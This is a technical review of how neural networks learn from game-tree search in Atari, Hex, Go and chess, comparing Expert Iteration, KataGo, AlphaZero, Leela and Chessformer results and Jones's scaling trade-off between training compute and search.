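| Game | Search | Network trained on the search's games | Network with interleaved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,676 | 5,702 |
| Breakout | 406 | 269 | 380 |
| Enduro | 788 | 692 | 741 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 19,890 | 20,025 |
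| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,760 | 2,995 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 680 | 692 |

Anthony and colleagues describe these networks as falling well short of the search. This is clearly true in Space Invaders, and the networks' average scores in the main comparison are lower than those in the table (the interleaved version averaged 215 in Breakout, for example). At their best, though, the interleaved networks came close to the search in most of the games. Part of the remaining gap arose because the search had access to the full game state, while the networks received only the last four screen frames.

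Training on the action values did not generally work better than training on the chosen action, even though the values contain more information. The network trained on values averaged 2,405 in Beam Rider and 1,024 in Seaquest, less than half the averages of the network trained on chosen actions. It scored slightly higher in Enduro and Q*bert.

### Expert Iteration in Hex

Anthony and colleagues developed Expert Iteration independently of AlphaGo Zero and tested it on a 9 by 9 Hex board. The tree search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches each one, and a new apprentice learns from the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

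Their first experiment compared two training targets. A plain MCTS, with random playouts and 10,000 simulations per move, analysed 100,000 positions. One network learned to predict the move the search chose, and the other learned to predict the share of visits each move received. They predicted the chosen move almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent respectively, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, with a margin of error of 13.

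Anthony and colleagues suggest that using visit shares as the training target penalises mistakes according to how much they matter. Suppose the search gives two moves 51 and 49 per cent of its visits, but the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which puts them in the wrong order. With the chosen move as the target, the network's loss is 0.41 nats higher than if the probabilities were swapped. With the visit shares as the target, the difference is only 0.008. It rises to 0.36 if the visits are split 95 to 5, so a wrong order adds more to the loss when the search has a clear preference. The shares also carry information about second and third choices, which is useful when the network later guides a search.

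The next step used the same idea as interleaved training in Atari. The current network played games to reach 300,000 new positions, the search analysed them, and training on the results added 120 Elo points. Without using any search, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to copy, a result statistically indistinguishable from an even match. That search was general-purpose and used random playouts, so it was much weaker than a search guided by a trained network.

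When this network guided the search, it won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search with the same number of simulations. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but the plain search scored only 56 per cent against the original when given twice as many simulations. The guidance therefore improved play far more than spending the same computing time on extra simulations would have.

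Anthony and colleagues then ran the whole loop and compared large, infrequent updates with small, frequent ones. The first version generated 243,000 expert moves before training each new network on them. Two others updated the network after smaller additions of data and kept training on earlier moves. Both became substantially stronger than the first. With frequent updates, the search uses the improved network sooner and so produces better data for the next update. Keeping all the old data seemed slightly better than keeping only the most recent 243,000 moves.

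Later apprentices, which are networks playing without search, comfortably outplayed experts from earlier in training, which are searches guided by earlier apprentices. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that gains accumulate from round to round. With 10,000 simulations, the final program won 59.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program that used 100,000 simulations.

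AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as Anthony and colleagues did, so it could take its value targets from games played with search. Anthony and colleagues could not generate enough of these games, so they estimated values from games between apprentices, the networks playing without search. Those games measure how a position turns out for weaker players. They also skipped AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test of each new network because it would have taken too much computation, and found that training still improved consistently.

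### Additional targets in KataGo

A 200-move game provides 200 search targets for the policy output, because each position has its own visit shares. All 200 positions share a single win or loss, so the value output has much less to learn from than the policy output.

A second target can make up for some of this. Silver and colleagues found that training one network to predict both moves and results, instead of two separate networks, made it slightly less accurate at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and the program gained about 600 Elo points. Some of the gain came from faster computation, but they attribute more of it to the shared internal representation, which has to serve both purposes.

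*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) takes this further with KataGo, an open-source Go program whose network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. Suppose a player loses because the opponent captures a group of stones that the network had considered safe. The network may need many similar games to learn the cause from the result alone, but the ownership target marks the captured stones directly. Wu offers this explanation as an intuition, without formal evidence, but he found in experiments that the ownership and score targets greatly speed up learning, even at strong amateur level.

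For the score, the network gives a probability to every possible winning margin. One part of the loss rewards a high probability for the exact margin. On its own, this part would penalize a prediction that is one point off as much as one that is ten points off. A second part compares the cumulative probabilities, so it penalizes near misses less. If the network puts all its probability on one margin, the second part is ten times as large for a ten-point error as for a one-point error.

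KataGo's network also learns to predict the search target for the opponent's next turn. The usual target covers only the current move, so this adds one more move of the line, which the network must predict from the current position alone. The program never uses this prediction in play, and its weight in the loss is 15 per cent of the main policy target's. In informal tests the benefit was very small. Wu did not try predicting moves further ahead, though he notes that an earlier Go program, Darkforest, did so when learning from recorded games.

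Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fifth of the self-play computation of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method, to reach a level that was probably professional. It needed 30 to 100 times less computation than Leela Zero to reach moderate to strong amateur levels. These figures reflect all of KataGo's changes, including a different network design and a varying number of simulations per search, so they do not isolate the effect of the targets. Wu also cautions that some of the techniques might need changing in much longer runs.

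### Learning from a fixed set of games

The searches during self-play take up most of the computation in this kind of training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) avoids running them by reusing games that Leela Chess Zero had already played. Its training data are self-play games from a run in April 2024, limited to those played after the program's strength had levelled off. In those games a 100-million-parameter transformer had guided a search of 600 nodes per move. The new networks learn to predict the search's visit distribution and the game's result, as in AlphaGo Zero, but they never guide the searches that produce their data.

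In the toy model, this is a single round with a strong starting point. If the old network, which guided the search, can handle positions d moves from the end, the new network can do better only if r · (d + h) is greater than d. With d = 20 and h = 3, the new network reaches 20.7 moves when r = 0.9, but only 18.4 when r = 0.8, which is worse than the old network.

The largest Chessformer outperformed the network that had generated its training data. It had 191 million parameters, nearly twice as many as that network, so the improvement could have come from the larger size as well as from the search targets. The comparison also does not show that the new network could beat the old one when the old one uses search.

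Monroe and colleagues also trained students on games generated by different kinds of network. Some teachers used convolutional networks, an older design that combines information from small neighbouring regions of the board, and others used Chessformers. The students reached virtually identical strengths, and Monroe and colleagues conclude that a teacher's strength matters far more than its network's architecture. They describe these as initial experiments and give no ratings. The comparison supports the view that the teacher's architecture matters little, but it is weaker evidence for how much strength matters because it varied only the architecture.

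The highest accuracy a student network can reach in predicting the search's choice is well below 100 per cent, because Leela's self-play contains some randomness and many positions have several equally good moves. Some of the student's disagreements with the search therefore do not weaken its play.

### Training on a written-out search

A network can also learn to reproduce the steps of a search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer to play chess and other board games by writing text. Given a position, the model lists moves with an estimated value for each, then names the best one.

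They then trained this model further on written search trees. The values came from Stockfish, and the trees followed the minimax rule, which judges a move by the opponent's best reply. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each turn and how deep to search. The model first rates the moves in the current position. It then writes out the positions after the most promising ones, rates the replies, carries the results back to the starting position, and chooses a move. This training lasted 20,000 steps; 40 per cent of the examples contained searches, and the rest were in the original format.

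In one example, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the continuations of three candidate moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. An AlphaGo Zero target for this position would contain the preference for g6 but not the continuations that justify it.

Schultz and colleagues call this procedure internal search because the model carries it out without an outside program. The model writes the lines as output, one token (a small unit of text) at a time, and each token requires another forward pass, so the search is not hidden inside a single pass. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, this training teaches the model to spend more computation on each move.

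The amount of computation can therefore vary. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 test positions, and its playing strength rose with larger searches, up to four moves wide and two deep. The model had not learned from the search examples to finish won games quickly, so Schultz and colleagues stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage. The ratings therefore do not measure how well the model turns such an advantage into a win.

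They also used the original model, without the training on written searches, to guide an ordinary MCTS. A hundred simulations raised its chess rating by 68 Elo points, and 2,000 raised it by 340. The model had already learned from Stockfish's evaluations, but an explicit search still improved its choice of moves.

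## How strong the networks are without search

Researchers can measure how close a policy network comes in playing strength to the search that trained it by turning off the search in a finished program and entering the network alone in a tournament as a separate player.

### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

Silver and colleagues had the larger of AlphaGo Zero's two networks play without search against other Go programs, after 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play. The programs that searched had five seconds per move. Three of the network's opponents were earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten professionals.

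| Player | Elo | Hardware | Record against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | none |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 60–0 in online games, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | beat Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 | one forward pass per move | none |

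(GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

The raw network finished 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, for an expected score of 37 per cent against it. AlphaGo Fan ran a tree search with playouts on 176 processors, so one pass through the 2017 network came close to the strength of a search program from two years earlier. Against AlphaGo Lee, which was much stronger, the raw network's expected score is about 2 per cent.

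The raw network never played a professional, so the evidence for its level in human terms is indirect. It was slightly weaker than a program that had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion.

The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search reflects a large difference in computation. At its self-play speed, AlphaGo Zero would run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds, while the raw network evaluates the position only once.

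At the top of the scale, one separate match supports the ratings. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts that it would score 87 per cent. It won 89 of their 100 games, with two hours of thinking time for each player.

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 is for one network from 2017. KataGo also plays from a single evaluation when it runs at one visit, but its networks have a different design and additional training targets, so that rating doesn't indicate how strong they are.

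### Networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In the most detailed chess study, Ruoss and colleagues trained student networks on the evaluations of Stockfish 16, which uses alpha-beta search instead of MCTS. Alpha-beta searches the legal moves to increasing depth and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Stockfish uses a small, fast network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. This search produces no visit shares for the students to copy. The trained students never guide the search, so this is a single round of distillation from a fixed teacher.

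The positions came from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had about 530 million positions, with an average of 29 legal moves each. Stockfish scored every position and every legal move in it. Its scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a winning percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns))

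An advantage of one pawn becomes 59 per cent, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75 per cent. Every forced checkmate counts as 100 per cent, regardless of how many moves it takes.

The comparison covered three prediction targets. An action-value network rates one candidate move at a time. A state-value network receives only a position, so it chooses a move by evaluating the position that each legal move leads to (one-ply value play). A behavioural cloning network predicts the move that Stockfish rated highest and needs only one forward pass per move.

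The comparison used networks of 9 million parameters and data from 1 million games. The last two columns come from separate tournaments, each with the behavioural-cloning network set at zero.

| Prediction target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
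| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on action values did no better than networks trained on state values when every network had 40 million examples. The action-value networks did much better when all the networks learned from the same games, but those games supply about 30 times as many action values as state values.

The best-move network was about 250 points behind in both tournaments. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that much of this gap may arise because the network learned nothing about the alternatives to the top move. The Hex experiment by Anthony and colleagues is consistent with this, since the network trained on visit shares was 50 points stronger than the one trained on chosen moves. AlphaZero-style policy networks learn from visit shares, so the weakness of behavioural cloning in these tournaments does not fully apply to them.

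### Size, depth and the remaining gap to Stockfish

For their main results, Ruoss and colleagues trained three action-value networks on all 15.3 billion examples.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token in each layer | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
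| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |

The first increase in size, to 15 times as many parameters, added 234 tournament points. The second roughly doubled the parameters by doubling the number of layers, and added only 40 points. Each tournament rating has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points. Against bots on Lichess, the second increase added 143 points, but those ratings are based on only 169 and 228 games.

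Larger networks also need enough data. With positions from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting details of the training examples that did not help in new positions. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games.

Another experiment varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Depth might matter because a network that works through a line of play step by step would need enough layers for the steps. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of the puzzles. Accuracy rose sharply between 4 and 8 layers and then levelled off. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that single training runs vary a good deal.

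Better labels made little difference to the smaller networks. Giving Stockfish half a second per move, ten times the usual limit, changed puzzle accuracy from 84.0 to 83.3 per cent.

None of the networks matched their teacher, Stockfish. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, Stockfish had a tournament rating of 2711, 412 points above the largest network. At that gap, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 9 per cent.

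Those 412 points reflect missing information as well as whatever part of Stockfish's calculation the networks failed to absorb. The networks receive the current position with almost none of the game's history, so they cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. They also cannot learn to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, because every forced mate has the same label.

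### AlphaZero and Leela with and without search

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks did learn from MCTS. Each program entered as three players, and every pair played 400 games.

| Program | Policy network alone | One-ply value play | MCTS with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero's policy network, playing without search, has an expected score of about 2 per cent against the same network with 400 simulations. Leela's has about 4 per cent. One-ply value play, which chooses the move leading to the position with the best value estimate, recovers 31 per cent of the rating gap for AlphaZero and 22 per cent for Leela.

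Differences between networks affected playing strength almost as much as search did. Leela's value network, looking one ply ahead, was rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Leela's policy network, using one forward pass, was rated almost the same as the 270-million-parameter transformer, which needs a pass for every legal move.

More evaluations do not always take more time. In Ruoss and colleagues' timings, Leela's policy network took 4.3 milliseconds per move, while value play and the 400-simulation search both took about 116. Value play used the hardware inefficiently because it evaluated the legal moves one after another. In this setup, the search was 440 points stronger than value play for the same time per move.

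It is unclear whether Leela was using a convolutional network or a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network called T82, with 15 blocks and 768 filters. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, list a T82 network with 15 layers and a width of 768 as a transformer with about 109 million parameters. These are probably the same network, so Leela's results should not be used to judge the older convolutional design.

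A fixed player's rating can differ between lists. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives AlphaZero's policy network 1620 points and its value play 1853, and credits both figures to Ruoss and colleagues. The figures probably come from an earlier version of the tournament. Both lists rate the largest transformer at 2299, but AlphaZero's policy rating differs between them by 157 points and its value rating by 139. The gap between the policy and value ratings varies less, at 233 points in Monroe and Chalmers's list and 215 in the other.

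### Architecture and size in the Chessformer results

Monroe and colleagues tested their largest Chessformer, a 191-million-parameter network trained on Leela's search results, against a convolutional network with 195 million parameters. The test also included the three Stockfish-trained transformers, with the rating of the largest again fixed at 2299. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per move.

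| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, one-ply value play | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Convolutional network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional network, one-ply value play | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Stockfish-trained, 9 million parameters | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
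| Stockfish-trained, 136 million parameters | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| Stockfish-trained, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The ratings have margins of error of 36 to 42 points. For players that evaluate every legal move, the operation counts assume 20 legal moves per position. Ruoss and colleagues give an average of about 30, which would make those counts about 50% higher.

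The Chessformer's policy network finished 278 points above the convolutional one, which corresponds to an expected score of 83 per cent, while using about 40 per cent less arithmetic. It also finished 206 points above the convolutional network's value play, with about 3 per cent of the arithmetic. The Chessformer has slightly fewer parameters, so parameter count cannot explain its advantage.

A convolutional layer combines each square with its neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes several layers to reach the opposite corner. A transformer's attention gives each square access to information from every other square within one layer.

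The Chessformer adjusts this attention to the geometry of chess by computing an extra weight for each pair of squares from a compressed description of the position. Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a white rook on c1. The ordinary attention scores favour important pieces anywhere on the board, and the extra weights favour squares that are a rook's move away. Adding the two directs attention from the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

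Architecture may not account for all 278 points. The Leela project trained the convolutional network separately, so the training data or the length of training could also have contributed. Monroe and colleagues ran a more controlled test with small networks that learned from the same data and differed mainly in how they represented the relations between squares.

| How the network represents the squares' positions | Parameters | Operations per evaluation | Elo |
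|---|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each square | 3.67 million | 210 million | 0 |
| Fixed weights for each horizontal and vertical distance | 3.67 million | 210 million | +40 |
| Weights computed from the position | 4.01 million | 228 million | +83 |
| Weights computed from the position, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million | −4 |

A network using the most flexible method matched one using the simplest method, despite being about a third smaller. This is good evidence that the representation of the board matters, although the test covers only one part of the difference between a Chessformer and a convolutional network.

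Larger networks of the same design still play better. Monroe and Chalmers rated the policy network of an earlier Chessformer at 2105 with 6 million parameters and 2347 with 243 million. This fortyfold increase in size added 242 points, less than the 278-point gap between the two designs of nearly equal size. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a network plays without search.

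The Chessformer's lead is smaller when both networks guide a search. In three matches of 2,000 games, with equal time for both sides, it led by between 105 and 112 rating points. Search may make up for some of the convolutional network's weaknesses. About half of the games were drawn, which could also explain the smaller lead, because draws pull the score towards 50 per cent and the rating difference towards zero.

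### Training a network to play without search

The search's choice is not always the best move for a player without search. A sacrifice may win only if every later move is exact, and the raw network may not find those moves. The raw network also reaches positions that were missing from its training games. Imitation had the same weakness in Atari, where interleaved training addressed it.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct for this by further training a network on games it played against itself without search. They started with the Leela network they identify as the 2374-rated Chessformer. They rewarded the network according to the result of each game and added a penalty to keep its move probabilities close to the original ones.

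After 2,000 training steps, the best version in Miłosz and colleagues' tournament was 16.6 points stronger than the original, with a margin of error of 8.3. It scored 52 per cent in a direct 1,000-game match. They caution that they chose this version from many, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The short correction revealed little hidden strength, though longer training might achieve more.

One comparison network trained directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it became 258 points weaker and scored only 22 per cent against the original network. Training only on puzzles, which are designed to contain a decisive tactic, apparently damaged its play in positions without one, which make up most of a game.

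Puzzle scores also failed to track playing strength in the earlier tournament. The 270-million-parameter transformer solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles and AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6 per cent, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher. Leela's policy network solved only 88.6 per cent but had almost the same rating as the transformer.

How well a network predicts expert moves is another imperfect measure of its strength. In Go, Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games, and it predicted 54.3 per cent of professional moves. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, which had the same architecture but taught itself, predicted only 49.0 per cent, yet it was a much stronger player with search.

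Strength also depends on how a move is chosen from the policy. A raw network always plays the most probable move, but a program can instead pick a move at random according to the probabilities. Miłosz and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with the original Chessformer. One used the probabilities unchanged. The other, which concentrated them on the top moves whenever the value output predicted the result with high confidence, was 361 points stronger. The less probable moves often include weak ones, and a player who picks at random will choose some of them over a whole game.

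### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

Ruoss and colleagues call their largest network's play grandmaster level because it was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess. Against bots it was rated 2299. The 596-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the network played 174 games against humans and 228 against bots, enough to estimate each rating to within roughly 50 or 60 points.

The network's ratings of 2299 in the bot pool and 2895 among humans are not on the same scale. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move was rated only 2940 in the bot pool, although the best chess programs are far stronger than any human. The network's 2299 therefore does not mean that it plays like a human with that rating, nor does its 2895 make it nearly as strong as Stockfish.

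Miłosz and colleagues argue that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence and prefer the word "master". The international federation awards the grandmaster title for results in over-the-board tournaments with long (classical) time limits. Almost all the evidence from games against humans comes from Lichess blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The only other games against humans that Miłosz and colleagues found reported for any network of this kind were a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. They add that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of the same strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits.

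A slower game would help the human but not the network, so blitz probably shows the network in its most favourable light.

The player on Lichess also used some search. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent, the program used Stockfish to confirm that they were winning, and then played the one that Stockfish ranked highest. This stopped the network from switching between different ways to win. A separate rule treated a move as a draw if it would repeat the position for a third time. The network reached its winning positions without Stockfish, but the 2895 rating is for the combined system.

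Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim of "grandmaster level" to play against humans. With that limit, the label fairly describes an online blitz rating, but it may not describe strength in slow tournament games. "Master" is a safer label, though the evidence for it comes from the same online games and computer tournaments.

The Chessformer's rating in a computer tournament is 75 points above that of the Stockfish-trained network. Adding those points to the Stockfish-trained network's rating of 2895 against humans would not give the Chessformer's strength against humans.

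### Why the gaps in Go and chess are not comparable

Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network in Go. In chess, it added 693 to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. The smaller gains in chess do not support the conclusion that a network can absorb far more of the search in chess than in Go.

AlphaGo Zero searched for five seconds per move, or perhaps 20,000 simulations, while the chess programs ran only 400 per move. A longer search in chess would have widened the gap.

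Draws also reduce rating differences in chess. A player who wins half of the games and draws the rest scores 75 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of only 191 points. Silver and colleagues played their Go matches with 7.5 points of compensation for White. The half point prevents ties, so a player who never loses scores 100 per cent.

A game of Go also contains more decisions. Suppose a raw network has a 2 per cent chance on each move of making a mistake that loses the game against a strong opponent. It would play 40 moves without such a mistake 45 per cent of the time, but 120 moves only 9 per cent of the time. The same reliability per move would therefore produce a much larger rating gap in the longer game.

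The chess and Go gaps were also measured differently. The chess ratings come from a tournament in which the raw networks played directly against the same networks with search. The Go gap is too large to measure that way, so its estimate relies on games against programs of intermediate strength.

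## How much training compute replaces how much search

The tournaments in chess and Go compared finished networks with and without search. Measuring how much extra training a raw network would need to match one that searches requires many networks trained with different amounts of compute, each playing with several search sizes. Jones (2021) ran such an experiment in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

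### The experiment in Hex

Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using his own implementation of AlphaZero. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved each one at up to 21 points during training, which gave him 2,800 snapshots. Every training search used 64 nodes (simulations).

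The snapshots for each board size then played one another, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in total. Both players used a 64-node search. Jones set the rating scale so that MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, has a rating of zero. A player that moves at random on the 9×9 board is rated about −2,000. The best snapshots did about as well as MoHex over 128 games, so the experiment covers the whole range from random to perfect play.

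For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these ratings stay flat at the level of random play, then climb in a straight line, then level off at zero. On the straight part, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. As a check, Jones also rated the snapshots using only their games against one top player, which gave a slope of 600 points.

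At 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a player with twice its opponent's compute leads by about 150 points and wins 70 per cent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it with a toy contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many numbers wins two-thirds of the time. Jones wonders whether training in Hex amounts to collecting a larger pool of strategies, but accepts that the resemblance may be a coincidence. The match is also loose, since a win rate of exactly two-thirds would mean a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase.

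Perfect play takes about seven times as much training compute for each step up in board size. Results on small boards predicted results on larger boards well, but Jones measured the trade-off between training and search only on the 9×9 board.

### Trading training for search

For that measurement, Jones had a selection of 9×9 snapshots play with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes, then compared players of equal strength. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut test-time compute about fifteenfold without losing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single node, which leaves the raw network to choose the move. Written as a formula, the rule for players of a given strength is

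test-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

where the exponent comes from log 15 / log 10 = 1.18.

Two worked examples illustrate what this rate would mean in practice. They are calculations from Jones's figures, not results that he reports.

On Jones's fitted line, a network for a 9×9 board that took 10^15 arithmetic operations to train and plays with a 64-node search rates about −620 points. Replacing the whole search means cutting test-time compute by a factor of 64, which takes log 64 / log 15 ≈ 1.54 tenfold increases in training compute. Since 10^1.54 is about 34, the raw network would need about 34 times as much training compute, or 3.4 × 10^16 operations. This is within the range of Jones's experiment, whose largest runs had a limit of 10^17. The calculation assumes that the network stays the same size, so that one forward pass takes a sixty-fourth as much compute as the search.

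The second example asks when a larger training run pays for itself. If training costs C and each searched move costs t, then playing n moves costs C + n·t in total. With ten times the training and a fifteenth of the search, the total is 10C + n·t/15. The two are equal when

n = 9C / (14t/15) ≈ 9.6 · C/t

Jones found that a network with two layers of 512 neurons was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. One forward pass takes about 500,000 operations, so a 64-node search takes about 3.2 × 10^7. With C again at 10^15, the larger training run saves as much compute in search as it added in training after about 300 million moves. One player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so this is more than seven million games, compared with about 500,000 for the average snapshot in Jones's tournament.

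If self-play searches account for nearly all the training compute, C/t is roughly the number of moves the program searched during training. The larger run then saves compute overall once the finished player has made about ten times that many moves.

A second tenfold increase in training compute takes ten times as much extra compute as the first and saves a fifteenth as much per move, so the program must play 150 times as many moves before the savings make up for the extra training. When the total number of moves is known in advance, the formula shows that a program reaches a given strength with the least total compute if training uses about 1.18 times as much as all later play. A program that has to choose a move in a millisecond may need the extra training even if it never plays enough moves to save that much compute.

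Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across the whole distribution of positions. This accounts for the huge difference in the absolute amounts of compute. In the worked example, training uses as much compute as choosing 30 million moves by search. But his explanation doesn't show why the rate should be fifteen to ten, or whether another game would have the same rate.

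Jones's search also differs from AlphaZero's. He adapted a method from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that computes the improved policy directly instead of counting visits, and he found that it let him use far fewer nodes. The trade-off between training compute and search might be different with a conventional search, especially at small sizes.

### Search still helps after long training

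A raw network can catch up with an earlier searching player but never closes the gap to a current one. After 34 times as much training, the network in the first example matches the earlier player, but adding a 64-node search to this better network puts the searching player ahead again. At 500 points per tenfold increase in training, the lead stays at about 770 points until both players come close to perfect play.

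Results from MuZero in full-size Go fit this pattern. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained one network with 800 simulations per move and tested it at successive stages of training with searches of many sizes. Longer searches made it much stronger throughout training. They were studying how search improves on the policy network and did not calculate how much training would offset a given number of simulations, so their results do not test Jones's rate.

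MuZero's trained Go network also kept playing better with longer searches, up to 10 seconds per move, although its training searches took only about 0.1 seconds. It matched a version of the search that used the real rules of Go instead of MuZero's learned model.

In Atari games, search added much less. Average scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, and MuZero played well using the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the raw policy had learned to internalise the benefits of search. They also suspect that MuZero's learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would make its searches less useful. A small gap between playing with and without search can therefore result from a weak search as well as a strong network.

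### Search during training and search during play

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the ways MuZero benefits from search. It tested MuZero on 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and three tasks with simulated bodies. Some versions used the full search only to produce training targets, others only to choose moves during training, and others for both. All played without search in the final test. The table gives the median score across tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

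| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came through training. A network trained on full searches kept about nine-tenths of the program's score when it played without searching. It might have scored slightly higher if it had always played its most probable move instead of sampling moves according to their probabilities.

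But tasks varied widely around that median. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging a double pendulum upright, benefited strongly from search in the final test. In a further experiment on the seven tasks other than Go, search during play added a median of 7.4 percentage points. Raising the number of simulations to 625, far more than in training, lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual search, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that in such tasks extra computation might help more if used for further training on data the program has already collected.

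They also varied the depth of the training searches. Searching only two moves ahead was enough to train a reasonably strong raw policy, even in Go and Sokoban, although deeper searches helped in both. This is consistent with the idea that repeated rounds of training can build on short searches. Training search depth is therefore a poor measure of how much calculation the final network can replace.

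### Larger networks or more simulations

Extra training compute can go toward more self-play, a larger network, or both. A larger network also takes more compute every time the program uses it, which Jones's single exchange rate does not show. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied network size in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer, repeating the training six times for each size. Every player in the main experiments used 300 simulations per move, both in training and in the tournament.

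The ratings followed a formula for the expected score of player i against player j:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (X_j / X_i)^α)

X can be either the number of parameters or the training compute. For parameters, α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, provided the networks had trained for long enough. For training compute, with the best network size at each budget, α was 0.55 in both games. A tenfold increase in X adds 400α Elo points, which is about 350 for parameters and 220 for training compute.

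The same calculation for Jones's Hex players gives an α of about 1.3, so ten times the training compute corresponds to an expected score of 95 per cent in Hex, compared with only 78 per cent in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros do not know why the results differ. They suggest that the cause may be the games themselves, or that Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. The 500-point slope does not hold even for other small board games, and the exchange rate may not either.

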